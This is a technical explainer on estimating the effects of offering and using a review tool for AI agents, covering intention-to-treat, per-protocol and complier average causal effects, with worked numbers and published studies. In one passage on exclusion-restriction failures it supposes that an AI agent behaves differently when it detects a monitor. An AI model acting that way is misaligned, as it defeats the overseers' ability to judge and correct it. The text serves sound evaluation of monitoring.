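*Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to tamoxifen, a breast-cancer drug that nearly 55% of patients in some studies stopped taking before the recommended five years. *Risk-set reconstruction balance* (Nonomiya, 2026) cites a review in which only 42 of 113 studies using the method checked whether weighting had balanced the groups' characteristics. Nonomiya proposes testing whether the remaining copies, once weighted, resemble the full set just before censoring.

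### When the weights give the wrong answer

The weights can correct only for influences on use that the firm has recorded. Suppose operators reviewed the 200 non-production tasks on a hunch, and 10% of those tasks would have gone wrong without a review. The other 8,800 have 70 incidents, which keeps the average risk of non-production tasks without review at 1%. Reviews still halve every risk, so the true overall risk remains 0.95% if operators review everything and 1.9% if they review nothing.

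But the 200 reviewed tasks now have 10 incidents, each with a weight of 45. The estimated risk if operators review everything rises to 5.0%, while the estimate if they review nothing is 1.7%. An analyst who didn't know about the hunches would conclude that reviews nearly triple the risk. The firm could reduce this problem by asking operators to quickly rate their concern about every task, including those they don't review.

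A trial with a control arm provides a partial check. If having the button changes nothing on unreviewed tasks, the risk in the control arm is the risk of reviewing nothing, and the weighted estimate should match it. Here the figures would be 1.9% and 1.7%. With 10,000 tasks per arm, chance could easily produce that gap, so the check would probably not reveal the problem.

The method also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of task must have some chance of either choice. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, distinguishes choices that are impossible from those that are merely rare or absent in the data. If the tool can't read a certain kind of file, the firm should exclude those tasks from the rule. If operators never reviewed a kind of task, as with the harmless-looking tasks in the first invented trial, the weight would be one divided by zero, and the log would contain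 no evidence of what reviewing such tasks would achieve. Recording more influences on use can make this problem worse, because it divides the tasks into smaller groups.

Estimates are unstable when they depend on choices that operators rarely made. The 200 reviewed non-production tasks represent 9,000, so their single incident counts as 45. Even if their true risk is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no incidents among them and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. The estimate for reviewing everything would fall to 0.5% with no incidents and rise to 1.4% with two, which would make reviewing everything look no better than reviewing production tasks alone.

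Nonomiya measures this loss of information with a standard statistic, the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which is about 246 for the 1,000 reviewed tasks. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to steady the estimate, but capping brings back some of the imbalance the weights were meant to remove. With a cap of 10, the reviewed tasks have 60 weighted incidents in 3,000 weighted tasks, a risk of 2.0%, which would make reviews look useless.

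The estimate for "review production tasks only" doesn't depend on those 200 tasks. Its standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for "review every task". In general, a log gives better evidence about rules that resemble what operators already do.

### Compulsory reviews may be different reviews

The rule must also be specific enough that every way of following it leads to the same outcome. Voinot and colleagues call a version of this assumption strong, and it is hard to satisfy with a rule that says only "press the button". Suppose operators read the result carefully in half of the 800 production reviews, which cuts the risk to 2%, and click past it in the other half, where the risk is 8%. The average is the 5% in the example. Under a rule requiring review of every production task, those tasks would have 20 incidents if operators read every result carefully and 80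 if they clicked past every one. The estimate of 50 assumes that operators would still read half of the results carefully.

Making reviews compulsory could change that mixture. Operators in the example chose to run their reviews, usually because something worried them. Under "review every task", they would run ten times as many, mostly on harmless work, and might grow bored, as the university tutors did with their weekly quota. If operators clicked past every compulsory review of a production task, the production-only rule would leave 170 incidents (1.7%), more than the 149 under the current voluntary arrangement. Compulsory reviewing might instead improve reviews, for instance if practice made operators better at interpreting the results.

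Weighting can't show what effect compulsory reviews would have, because the log contains only voluntary ones. The firm could find out by imposing the rule on a randomly chosen half of its operators and comparing all their tasks with all the other operators' tasks. This would be an intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis of the rule, so the estimate would reflect any disobedience.

### Which effect a trial should put first

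*Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) discusses per-protocol analysis for trials run under everyday conditions, where many people depart from their assigned treatment. In their textbook, Hernán and Robins argue that relying only on the intention-to-treat effect is hard to justify when non-adherence is substantial. They recommend also estimating the per-protocol effect by treating the trial as an observational study and adjusting for the reasons people depart from the protocol.

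Murray and colleagues' case for per-protocol analysis is strongest for harms. They report that in a trial of hormone therapy after the menopause, the ITT analysis found a 25% higher hazard of breast cancer among women assigned to hormones, but only 58% of those women were still taking them by six years. The adjusted per-protocol analysis estimated a 68% higher hazard. The eight-year risk rose by 0.83 percentage points in the ITT analysis and 1.44 in the per-protocol analysis, a difference that matters to a woman who intends to take the drug as instructed. Similarly, a monitoring tool whose reviews sometimes broke working systems could look safe in a trial where operators rarely ran them.

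An ITT analysis can favour one of two equally effective treatments, although its defenders often say that it at least errs on the side of caution. *Causal Inference* gives an example in which an expensive painkiller and ibuprofen work equally well, but more patients stop taking ibuprofen because of a mild side effect. The ITT analysis then wrongly favours the expensive drug. A trial of two equally accurate monitoring tools could similarly favour the one that operators found less annoying, though a buyer might well want the comparison to reflect that difference.

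The case for keeping ITT primary is that it needs fewer assumptions. A European consensus on trials in inflammatory bowel disease, *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, recommends ITT as the main analysis and allows per-protocol analysis as a secondary one, because ITT is less likely to overestimate a treatment's benefit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often can't fully specify a per-protocol analysis in advance, because they don't know how many people will depart from the protocol or why. That leaves researchers more room to choose a method after seeing the results.

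Adjustment can also make estimates less precise. In PREDIMED, a trial of Mediterranean diets, the ITT analysis found 12.9 fewer cardiovascular events per 1,000 people after three years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 21.1). The per-protocol estimate was larger, at 21.3 fewer, but its interval was wider (3.8 to 44.8). Researchers also can't be sure that they have adjusted for enough, and that doubt remained even after Murray and Hernán reanalysed the Coronary Drug Project.

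Murray and colleagues recommend reporting both the ITT and per-protocol effects. For an optional monitoring tool, the ITT effect should come first, because it matches the decision to buy and doesn't require the evaluator to know why operators pressed the button. Operators' hunches are harder to account for than patients' health, which researchers measure at regular visits in many drug trials. A per-protocol estimate is still useful for choosing which rule to test, and in the invented example the firm would use it to start with production tasks.

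## The effect where the offer changes use: the complier average causal effect

Offering the button cut the firm's incident rate by 0.3 percentage points across all tasks, although operators reviewed only one task in ten. If the whole reduction came from the reviewed tasks, the rate on those tasks must have fallen by ten times as much, or 3 points. This division estimates the complier average causal effect (CACE), the average effect of use on tasks that operators review because they have the offer. Unlike weighting, this method doesn't require a record of why operators pressed the button, because it compares only whole arms, which the lottery made alike.

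Economists call the offer an instrumental variable, or instrument. It changes use and has no other connection with the outcome.

### Deriving the estimator

Every task is a complier, a never-user, an always-user or a defier. Let *c*, *n*, *a* and *d* be the shares of the four types, and let Δ be the average effect of the offer on a type. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is then a weighted sum:

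ITT = *c* × Δ(compliers) + *n* × Δ(never-users) + *a* × Δ(always-users) + *d* × Δ(defiers)

The sum already assumes no interference between tasks, because otherwise a task would not have a single result with the offer and a single one without it. Random assignment then lets the analyst estimate the left-hand side from the two arms' incident rates.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the offer affects incidents only through use of the tool. Never-users and always-users do the same thing with or without the offer, so Δ is zero for both and the two middle terms vanish. For compliers, the assumption means that the effect of the offer is the effect of the review. Athey and Imbens call it a strong assumption and point out that random assignment does not justify it.

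Monotonicity is the assumption that the offer makes no task less likely to get a review. It rules out defiers, so *d* is zero and only the compliers' term remains:

ITT = *c* × CACE

The analyst can estimate *c* from the rates of use. Operators in the offered arm use the tool on compliers and always-users, while those in the control arm use it only on always-users. Subtracting one rate from the other gives (*c* + *a*) − *a* = *c*. The last assumption is that this difference isn't zero, since the final step is to divide by it:

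CACE = ITT / (rate of use in the offered arm − rate of use in the control arm)

If the control arm has no access to the tool, two of the five assumptions are easy to meet. Monotonicity holds because there can be no always-users or defiers, and the difference in use is above zero if any operator offered the tool uses it. Agniel, Han and Cefalu (2019), in *Synthetic estimation for the complier average causal effect*, call this condition strong monotonicity. The analyst still needs random assignment, no interference and the exclusion restriction for never-users.

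When operators in both arms can use the tool, the analyst has to divide the ITT effect by the difference in use between the arms. Suppose operators run private copies of the tool on 400 tasks in each arm, whatever the lottery decides, and the offer adds another 1,600 reviews in the offered arm. The private reviews prevent 12 of the 300 incidents the control arm would otherwise have, so the ITT effect shrinks to (240 − 288)/20,000 = −0.24 points. Dividing by the 8-point difference in use gives the correct effect, −3.0 points. Dividing by the offered arm's 10% take-up would give −2.4 points.

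### The result in the invented trial

In the original version of the trial, the control arm has no access, so

CACE = −0.3 / 0.10 = −3.0 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.7 points to a fall of 5.3. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed tasks had suggested that reviews tripled the risk. The division gives the right answer from the same records, without using the hidden cells.

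The analyst can also recover the compliers' risk in each condition. With a review, it is the incident rate on reviewed tasks in the offered arm, 60/2,000 = 3%. Without a review, it is hidden inside the control arm's overall rate of 1.5%, which averages compliers (10% of tasks) and never-users (90%). Under the exclusion restriction, never-users have the same risk in both arms, and the unreviewed tasks in the offered arm show that this is 1.0%. Therefore

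compliers' risk without a review = (1.5% − 0.9 × 1.0%) / 0.1 = 6%

and a review halves it, whereas incidents across the whole arm fell by only 20%.

*Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance* (Ren, 2021) gives a general formula for this risk ratio that also allows for always-users. Ren warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Here the denominator comes from subtracting 180 incidents from 300, and the approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.77. If operators had reviewed only 2% of tasks, with the same risks on those tasks and the same 300 incidents in the control arm, the subtraction would be expected to leave 24 incidents, with a standard error of about 24. Chance could then easily make the compliers' estimated risk without a review zero or negative.

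### Why dividing adds no evidence

Dividing by take-up increases the estimate tenfold, but it also increases the standard error tenfold, from about 0.115 points to about 1.16. Both the effect of the offer and the effect of use are therefore 2.6 standard errors from zero. If a trial can't show that offering the tool helps, dividing by take-up won't show that using it does.

An Anderson–Rubin interval, a method devised in 1949, makes the connection exact. The analyst picks a candidate value for the effect of a review and subtracts it from the outcome of every reviewed task. If the candidate is correct, the two arms should then have the same average outcome, apart from chance. The interval contains every candidate for which a test finds no significant difference between the arms. When the candidate is zero, the analyst subtracts nothing, so the test is the ITT test. For the invented trial, this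 method also gives a fall of between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

The method matters more when the offer barely changes use. Economists call such an offer a weak instrument. Suppose the firm runs a pilot with 200 tasks in each arm, and operators have private copies of the tool. They review 14 tasks in the offered arm and 10 in the control arm. The offered arm has three incidents and the control arm has five. The ITT effect is −1 point and the difference in use is 2 points, so the estimated effect of a review is −50 points. If operators had reviewed nine tasks in the offered arm instead of 14, the difference in use would have been −0.5 points and the estimate +200 points, which is impossible because a risk can't change by more than 100 points.

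*Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (Zhong, Johansson and Zhang, 2023) describes four shapes that a test-based interval can take: an ordinary interval, the whole number line, two separate pieces extending to infinity in opposite directions, or an empty set. The pilot's interval is the whole line, so the pilot provides no information about the effect of a review. An empty set suggests that the model behind the test is wrong, for instance because it assumes that a review has the same effect on every complier.

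Zhong and colleagues find these shapes awkward in practice and offer an interval that is always finite and lets the effect vary. But they prove its accuracy only for large samples, and a finite interval around −50 points could give false confidence. A common check for a weak instrument is the F statistic, which here is the difference in use divided by its standard error, then squared. By a traditional rule of thumb, a value below 10 is a warning. The pilot's value is 0.7. The invented trial's value is above 2,000, so its interval is wide because incidents are rare, not because the instrument is weak.

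### Two-stage least squares

Most statistical software calculates the CACE by two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts use from the offer. In the invented trial, it predicts 0.10 for every offered task and 0 for every control task. The second stage regresses incidents on predicted use. The incident rate falls by 0.3 points as predicted use rises by 0.10, so the slope is −3.0 points, the same as before. The analyst should let the software run both stages together, because standard errors from a separate second regression don't account for use having been predicted.

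The advantage of the regression form is that the analyst can add covariates, which are facts about a task recorded before the lottery. Ren shows that simply adding them to both stages can make the estimate less precise. Letting their influence differ between the arms avoids this problem in large samples. Using logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome does not reliably avoid it without a further correction. Ren advises caution with that correction when the outcome is rare.

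For a rare outcome, covariates that predict incidents do little to improve precision. Even if the firm recorded which tasks had a 6% risk of an incident and which had a 1% risk, adjusting for this would shrink the standard error by less than 1%, because most of the variation comes from chance in which risky tasks go wrong.

Covariates that predict use can help much more. If the firm could tell in advance which tasks operators would review, it could compare just those tasks, 2,000 in each arm, and the interval would narrow to 1.7 to 4.3 points. Real predictions would be imperfect, but leaving out tasks that operators almost never review would still remove much of the noise.

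Another way to reduce noise is to accept some bias. Agniel and colleagues note that as-treated and per-protocol comparisons usually vary less from sample to sample than the instrumental-variable estimate, especially when compliers are few. They combine the estimates in proportions chosen to minimise the expected squared error. In the invented trial, the as-treated comparison would deserve little weight because it is wrong by 5 points, more than four times the standard error of the instrumental-variable estimate.

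### Who the compliers are

In the firm's trial, the compliers are the tasks that worry their operators, so the 3-point effect describes reviews of worrying tasks only.

If the firm randomises operators and counts anyone who ever presses the button as a user, a complier is a person. Suppose each arm has 200 operators with 100 tasks each, and 80 of the operators with the button do all 2,000 reviews. Take-up by operator is 40%, so the CACE is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75 points. This is the fall in the incident rate across all of a user's tasks, of which they review a quarter on average. It is consistent with the 3-point figure, since a quarter of 3 is 0.75, but a reader who doesn't know the unit could think that the figures came from two tools, one four times as effective as the other.

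The analyst can't identify the compliers in the control arm, but can still describe them as a group. With no access in the control arm, the reviewed tasks in the offered arm are all compliers, and the lottery ensures that those in the control arm resemble them. When some tasks are always-users, the reviewed tasks are a mixture, and the analyst needs a formula:

share of compliers with a feature = share of all tasks with it × (difference in use among tasks with the feature / difference in use among all tasks)

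For example, suppose that 15% of the firm's tasks involve a database, and that the offer raises use by 40 percentage points on those tasks and by 10 points overall. Then 15% × 40/10 = 60% of complier tasks involve a database, so the estimate is mostly about database work. We can describe compliers only by features that the firm recorded, which rarely include an operator's hunch about a task.

### A comparison with dropping non-compliers

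Papazoglou and colleagues simulated trials to compare the instrumental-variable estimate with the common per-protocol comparison, which drops non-compliers. They based the simulations on the trial of a breathing machine for pregnant women and ran each scenario 500 times, with 350 participants per run. Using the machine all night lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg on average. The researchers generated each woman's result both with and without the machine, so they could calculate the true effect for any group.

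They varied three things: whether women used the machine fully or not at all or could use it for part of the night, whether the control arm had access to it, and whether use depended on a woman's blood pressure. These are some of the results when the control arm had no access:

| Who went without the machine | Study's true CACE (mmHg) | Instrumental-variable estimate | Per-protocol estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
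| All-or-nothing use, women chosen at random | −5.01 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| All-or-nothing use, also all women with lower blood pressure | −5.51 | −5.51 | −5.00 |
| All-or-nothing use, also all women with higher blood pressure | −4.49 | −4.49 | −5.00 |
| Partial use allowed, also all women with lower blood pressure | −5.13 | −5.52 | −4.99 |
| Partial use allowed, also all women with higher blood pressure | −4.87 | −4.48 | −4.99 |

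When use was all-or-nothing, the instrumental-variable estimate was right on average in nearly every scenario. The per-protocol estimate was right only when non-compliance was random, or when both arms had access and the women whose use depended on their blood pressure always got the machine.

Papazoglou and colleagues conclude that per-protocol analysis is preferable when use is partial and the control arm has no access. That conclusion probably comes from how they defined the true effect. They could not apply the four types to partial use, so they counted as compliers everyone whose observed behaviour matched their assignment. In a control arm without access, this included every woman, even those who would never have used the machine. Averaging over this mixture gives the −5.13 in the table. Among women who used the machine all night, the average effect in that scenario was about −5.5,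 which matches the instrumental-variable estimate.

Very low compliance caused a more serious problem. In two scenarios with access in both arms and about 85% non-compliers, the instrumental-variable estimates were off by only 0.13 and 0.06 mmHg on average, but the estimate from a single trial could be far off. In one of the scenarios, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was about 3.6 mmHg, compared with 0.6 mmHg for the biased per-protocol estimate.

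The simulations probably understate this imprecision. They used a standard deviation of 1 mmHg for blood pressure, while the original trial's planned sample size implies about 8 mmHg. When use was all-or-nothing, they also assumed the exclusion restriction and monotonicity. The results therefore show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

### Offering and using a coding assistant

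*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports both the effects of offering developers GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as they type, and the effects of using it. Copilot writes code rather than checking it, but one outcome was how human reviewers judged the resulting work.

Microsoft gave a randomly chosen 50.4% of 1,746 developers access to Copilot from September 2022 and told them by email. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%, and in April the company opened access to the control group, who had begun asking for it. The researchers counted developers as users from their first use onwards, even if they later stopped, so the compliers are developers who tried Copilot because of the offer.

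The estimates for three measures of code quality are percentages of the average before the trial, with standard errors in brackets:

| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Effect of use | Effect of use, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers who approved a code change | +3.78 (1.16) | +24.02 (11.54) | +9.88 (3.28) |
| Change received at least one approval | +4.01 (1.92) | +17.83 (13.70) | +6.87 (4.08) |
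| Conflicts with other changes, per file | +1.65 (6.80) | −31.40 (44.92) | −9.50 (23.92) |

Reviewers approved 60% of the time before the trial. The offer raised approval by about 2 percentage points, and use raised it by about 14. The researchers prefer the weighted version, which gives more weight to weeks when adoption differed most between the groups; with it, the estimated effect of use is about 6 points. If Copilot's effect was the same every week, both versions estimate the same quantity and the weighted one is more precise. If the effect changed as the product improved, the two versions average over different periods.

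The second row illustrates why analysts should use the ITT test to decide whether there is any effect. The offer's effect on receiving an approval is statistically significant at the 5% level, but neither estimate of the effect of use is. A reader who saw only the effects of use might conclude that the trial had found nothing.

Division alone also can't explain how the columns differ. Dividing by a positive difference in use never changes an estimate's sign, yet in the third row the offer appears to increase conflicts and use appears to reduce them. All three estimates in that row are little more than noise, but the reversal suggests that the researchers used different data or model settings for the two calculations. An evaluator who publishes both effects should use the same sample and model for each and report the difference in use beside them, so that readers can check the division.

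In the study's headline result, which combines data from Microsoft and two other companies, using Copilot increased completed pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for review) by 26.08% (standard error 10.3). Cui and colleagues caution managers who want to estimate the effect of offering Copilot not to rely on the low adoption early in the trials, because adoption later rose sharply.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a field experiment on Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, gives another reason to estimate the effect of use. A firm may plan to reassign licences from people who seldom use them. The effect among current users is relevant to that plan, though the new licence holders may not benefit as much.

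### Whether an effect on compliers can guide a decision

Researchers disagree about whether an effect on compliers is worth knowing. The economist Angus Deaton objected in 2010 that the instrument determines which group the estimate describes, whether or not policymakers care about that group. The epidemiologists Sonja Swanson and Miguel Hernán argued in 2014 that nobody can identify the compliers, so a decision maker can't tell whom the effect applies to.

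Guido Imbens, who developed the modern interpretation of the estimator with Joshua Angrist in the 1990s, replied to Deaton that a credible answer for part of the population is better than none. On this view, researchers should report what the data show about compliers and argue separately about everyone else. Athey and Imbens still accept that the restriction to compliers is a "major concern" and that researchers may often care more about the average effect on everyone.

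The objection that compliers can't be identified is somewhat weaker for a monitoring tool with no access in the control arm, because the firm can list every reviewed task in the offered arm. Deaton's objection is harder to answer, because a stronger reminder or a faster review would change who the compliers are. When reminders at Microsoft raised sign-ups from 8.5% to 42.5%, most of the compliers were developers whom the first email had not persuaded, and Copilot may have helped them more or less than it helped the early adopters. Cui and colleagues note that the effect on compliers could be larger than the average effect if those with the most to gain respond to encouragement, or smaller if the people who respond write little code.

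The dispute matters most if management wants to make reviews compulsory. Nine-tenths of the tasks would then be never-users, and the CACE doesn't describe them. Applying the 3-point reduction to every task would predict a negative risk, since the average risk without reviews is only 1.5%. Applying the halving of risk instead would predict a fall to 0.75%, which is possible but untested, since nobody reviewed a never-user.

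Athey and Imbens describe how to check whether such an extrapolation is reasonable by comparing the outcomes of never-users and compliers when neither group gets the treatment. If their outcomes are similar, never-users might also respond to treatment as compliers do, though no data can confirm this. In the firm, the risk without a review is 1% for never-users and 6% for compliers, so the groups clearly differ.

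The analyst can instead calculate the range of effects that the data allow. At best, reviewing never-users' tasks would prevent all of their incidents, which would lower the overall incident rate by another 0.9 points. If reviews do no harm on average, and compulsory reviews of compliers work as well as voluntary ones, reviewing every task would cut the incident rate by between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

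This range is wide, but management can still use it with the CACE to compare costs. Voluntary reviews prevent one incident for every 33 reviews. The 18,000 extra reviews in each 20,000 tasks would prevent at most 180 incidents, or one for every 100 reviews, and possibly none. If an extra review costs as much as a voluntary one, the same money would prevent at most a third as many incidents when spent on extra reviews.

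## How the complier estimate fails for monitoring tools

The 3-point effect of a review comes from dividing a 0.3-point difference between the arms by a take-up of 10%, which multiplies any error in the difference by ten. If spillover shrinks the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect to 0.2 points, the estimated effect of a review falls to 2 points. Incidents that the firm records only because a review uncovered them distort the estimate in the same way. Even without spillover or recording errors, the estimate can be wrong if the button affects tasks that nobody reviews, if the offer discourages some reviews, or if the definition of use leaves some use out.

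### Effects on tasks that nobody reviews

The exclusion restriction fails if offering a review button changes the incident rate on tasks where nobody presses it. This could happen in several ways. Operators who have the button may read less of the agent's log because they trust that a check is available if anything looks odd. Or the button may make operators more careful by reminding them that agents make mistakes and that managers care about those mistakes. An AI agent might also behave differently if it can tell that a monitor is present.

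Let *p* be take-up, and let *d* now stand for the direct effect of the offer on never-users (not the share of defiers, as in the earlier derivation). If the control arm has no access to the tool, then

ITT = *p* × CACE + (1 − *p*) × *d*

and dividing by take-up gives

ITT / *p* = CACE + *d*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The last term is the bias. At 10% take-up, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 9, so the bias is nine times the direct effect. In the table below, a review lowers the risk by 3 points in every row, and only the incident rate on unreviewed tasks in the offered arm changes.

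| Incident rate on unreviewed tasks, offered arm | Incidents in the offered arm | ITT effect (points) | Estimated effect of a review (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (operators take more care) | 222 | −0.39 | −3.9 |
| 1.0% (no direct effect) | 240 | −0.30 | −3.0 |
| 1.2% (some complacency) | 276 | −0.12 | −1.2 |
| 1.33% (more complacency) | 300 | 0 | 0 |

An estimate of 3.0 and one of 3.9 differ by only 18 incidents in 18,000 tasks, and the analyst can't see this difference in the control arm's total.

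The ITT effect is still correct in every row, so it doesn't mislead a buyer. But at 1.33%, a designer who concluded that the reviews were useless might rebuild a detector that already works.

Sawada (2021) derives the same formula in *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* and points out that the bias is smaller than the direct effect only when take-up is above 50%. In a trial at AI Consult's initial take-up of 4%, the bias would have been 24 times any direct effect, and at the later take-up of 47%, about 1.1 times.

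The offer may also change how operators handle the tasks they do review. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the exclusion restriction fails if an algorithm's recommendation affects something the analyst's yes-or-no variable doesn't record, such as a person's effort or timing. If the button changes the risk by *d* on both reviewed and unreviewed tasks, apart from the effect of the review itself, the total error is *d*/*p*, or 10*d* at 10% take-up.

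Sawada's main example is a trial in rural Morocco in which a lender offered small loans in randomly chosen villages. The original researchers warned that the offer could affect people who never borrowed, partly through wages and competition and partly because the possibility of borrowing later might change their behaviour. Similarly, being able to ask for a review might change how an operator behaves even if they never ask for one.

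Among people who already had a business, 14.3% of those offered a loan took one, so the multiplier is about 6. The usual instrumental-variable estimate of the effect on sales was 2.29 on a logarithmic scale, while Sawada's estimate, which allows for a direct effect, was 1.03. The estimated direct effect on people who didn't borrow was 0.28, and six times that would more than explain the gap. However, the standard error of that direct effect was also 0.28, and the difference between the two estimates of the loan's effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.182). The trial therefore can't show whether the usual estimate was badly wrong or about right.

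### Evidence of complacency and added care

Developers who complacently treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code are responding to a result, so their complacency is part of the effect of using a check. To measure a direct effect, an evaluator needs cases where the tool gave no result.

The trial at the children's hospital in Nashville provides such cases, because specialists gave no advice about children whom the model didn't flag. Subtracting the flagged stays from the totals leaves 6 clots in 7,743 unflagged stays in the offered arm and 8 in 7,778 in the control arm. These counts show no sign that doctors became less watchful over unflagged children, but this is a weak test, since doctors may not have taken the specialists' silence as reassurance.

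The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1.2 fewer clots per 1,000 unflagged stays to 0.7 more. Even this narrow range would be too wide for a complier analysis. The offer raised the use of preventive blood thinners by only 0.9 percentage points, so 0.7 extra clots per 1,000 unflagged stays would shift the estimated effect of treatment by about 7 percentage points, more than the 5.4% clot rate among flagged children in the control arm.

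McLaughlin and Spiess tested recommendation algorithms on 1,083 people recruited online, who each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to no algorithm. Two of the algorithms gave no recommendation for some applicants.

| Algorithm | Gives advice on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No applicants | 69.5% |
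| Most accurate when acting alone | All applicants | 76.2% |
| Designed to add to what people already know | All applicants | 81.6% |
| Silent where people's own information should decide | Some applicants | 78.8% |
| Combines the last two designs | Some applicants | 80.1% |

Participants did well with the algorithms that were sometimes silent, which is some evidence against severe complacency. But their scores mix applicants with and without a recommendation. One could isolate the direct effect by looking only at the applicants for whom an algorithm was silent, and comparing the decisions of participants who had that algorithm with those of participants who had none. The experiment also took about 12 minutes, and participants saw an explanation of their algorithm. Operators who use a tool for months without knowing what it misses have more opportunity to become complacent.

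The direct effect could also be beneficial. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people may make better decisions when an algorithm is silent, because they have more time and effort left for those cases. They also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that withholding advice in some cases made people rely on it more when they received it. If operators respond similarly, a lottery that hides the button on half of all tasks could itself change how they treat a warning.

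### Reminders that put operators off

Monotonicity can fail only if the control arm also has access to the tool. A firm that has already installed a tool may not want to remove it, so it might leave the tool available in both arms and randomise a reminder to use it.

Athey and Imbens think defiers are unlikely in most experiments, because assigning people to a treatment gives them more reason to take it. They are less confident about studies in which court cases are randomly assigned to judges, because a judge who is stricter on average may still be more lenient towards a particular defendant.

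A reminder can also reduce reviews of some tasks even as it raises total use. Suppose it appears only on tasks that involve a database. Operators review more of those tasks, but they may start to assume that tasks without a reminder are safe, and skip some reviews that they would otherwise have run on a hunch.

In numbers, suppose that 12% of tasks are compliers, on which a review lowers the risk by 3 points. Another 2% are defiers, on which a review would have lowered the risk by 8 points because the operators' hunches were good. Then

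ITT = 12% × (−3) + 2% × (+8) = −0.20 points

difference in use = 12% − 2% = 10 points

and the estimated effect of a review is −2.0 points. That is smaller than the effect on either type of task. Averaged over all the tasks whose review depends on the reminder, the true effect is −3.7 points.

When there are defiers, the estimate differs from the effect on compliers. The error equals the share of defiers divided by the difference in use, times the gap between the effects on compliers and defiers. Here it is 2/10 × 5 = 1 point. The error is zero if reviews work equally well on both types, and it grows if the reminder barely changes total use. With 4% compliers, 2% defiers and the same effects as before, the estimate would be +2.0 points, and reviews would appear to cause incidents.

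Papazoglou and colleagues note that nobody can verify monotonicity, because researchers observe each case under only one assignment. Data can sometimes disprove it. If operators review fewer non-database tasks in the arm with reminders, beyond what chance would explain, some of those tasks must be defiers. But a rise in use for every recorded kind of task doesn't prove that there are no defiers, because compliers may outnumber them.

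A similar problem arises if the evaluator studies the effect of acting on a tool's advice. Monotonicity then means that a warning never makes an operator less likely to stop the agent. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a "defy" response, in which people do the opposite of what the algorithm recommends, and a "change" response, in which any recommendation reverses their decision. They assume neither occurs, and suggest that such responses usually require a badly designed algorithm or perverse incentives. A monitoring tool that shows a result only in doubtful cases could produce the "change" response, because an operator might reasonably treat even "no fault found" as a reason to worry.

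### When use is a matter of degree

So far, a task either gets a review or doesn't. If the firm randomises operators, some may review all their tasks and others only a few. An analyst may then want to count only the heavy users.

Suppose the control arm has no access to the button. In the treatment arm, 10% of operators review all their tasks, which lowers their incident rate by 3 points. Another 10% review half their tasks and get half the benefit, 1.5 points. The rest review nothing. The ITT effect is a reduction of 10% × 3 + 10% × 1.5 = 0.45 points. If the analyst counts as users only those who review at least three-quarters of their tasks, take-up is 10%, and the estimated effect of use is 0.45 / 10% = 4.5 points, although the actual effect for those users is 3 points.

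The error occurs because the analysis attributes the light users' benefit to the heavy users. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) points out that the four compliance types change when the definition of treatment changes. Under the threshold used here, light users count as never-users, so the offer has a direct effect on never-users. That effect averages 0.17 points, and multiplying it by nine gives the missing 1.5.

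*Coarsening Bias* (Marshall 2016) studies this problem in political science. Laws that raise the school-leaving age keep some students in school for an extra year who still don't finish high school. If that year affects how they vote, an analysis that records only whether people finished high school will credit its effect to finishing. In Marshall's British data, this error tripled the estimated effect of late high-school education on voting Conservative.

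The general formula is

estimate = Σ *p*ₜβₜ / *p*ₖ

where βₜ is the effect of moving up to level *t* from the level below, *p*ₜ is the share of people whom the offer moves up to or past that level, and *k* is the analyst's threshold. In the firm, the offer moves 20% of operators from reviewing nothing to reviewing half their tasks, and 10% from half to all. Each step is worth 1.5 points, so the estimate is (20% × 1.5 + 10% × 1.5)/10% = 4.5.

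The size of the error depends on the estimand. Marshall wants the effect of the step that crosses the threshold, here from half to all. The estimate of 4.5 is three times that effect. Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, consider the whole effect on people who cross the threshold. That effect is 3.0 here, so the estimate is 50% too large.

The simplest correction is to measure how much people use the tool. The offer raises the average share of tasks reviewed from 0% to 15%, and dividing 0.45 by 0.15 gives the correct 3.0. The regression in the simulations by Papazoglou and colleagues likewise used the fraction of the night for which each woman used the machine, so the instrumental-variable estimate didn't depend on where they set the threshold for compliance.

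This method estimates the average causal response, a weighted average of the effects of each step up in use. A step gets more weight if the offer moves more people through it. The average can mislead when the steps have different effects. Suppose operators gain 2.5 of the 3 points by reviewing half their tasks, because they check the riskiest work first. The average causal response is then 1.8 points per step. Doubling that to predict the effect of reviewing everything gives 3.7 points, which is more than anyone gains. Marshall suggests that the ITT effect may be preferable when effects vary this much between levels of use.

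If the control arm has no access to the tool, the analyst can also count any use, however light, as take-up. Take-up is then 20%, and the estimate in the original example is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 points. This is the correct average over heavy and light users, but a manager can't use it to work out the effect of heavy use or light use alone.

A reader can correct a published estimate only if the evaluators report the difference in use at every level. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) shows that multiplying the thresholded estimate by *p*ₖ/Σ*p*ₜ gives the average causal response. In the original example, the result is 4.5 × 10/30 = 1.5 points per step.

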